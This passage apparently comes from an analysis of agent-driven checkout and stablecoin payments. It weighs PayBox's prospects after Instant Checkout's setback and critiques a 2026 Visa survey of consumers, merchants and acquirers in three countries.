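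Instant Checkout's setback is bad news for PayBox if it happened because shoppers preferred to pay on a familiar website. It matters less if the problem was connecting enough shops, because PayBox relies on intermediaries for that. Either way, PayBox faces an extra obstacle because its users must first fund a crypto wallet, which Instant Checkout didn't require.

Surveys can help show whether people are open to such payments. In early 2026, Visa (2026) surveyed 5,241 consumers, 1,185 merchants and 150 acquirers, the companies that process card payments for merchants, in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Visa concluded that merchants must prepare for agents that search, choose and pay on a customer's behalf, and that existing payment systems can adapt to them. Visa runs one of those systems, so it has an interest in both conclusions. The three countries also can't represent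 the worldwide market that MoonPay wants to serve, and a shopper who would let an agent reorder detergent on a credit card might still refuse to hold stablecoins for the agent to spend.
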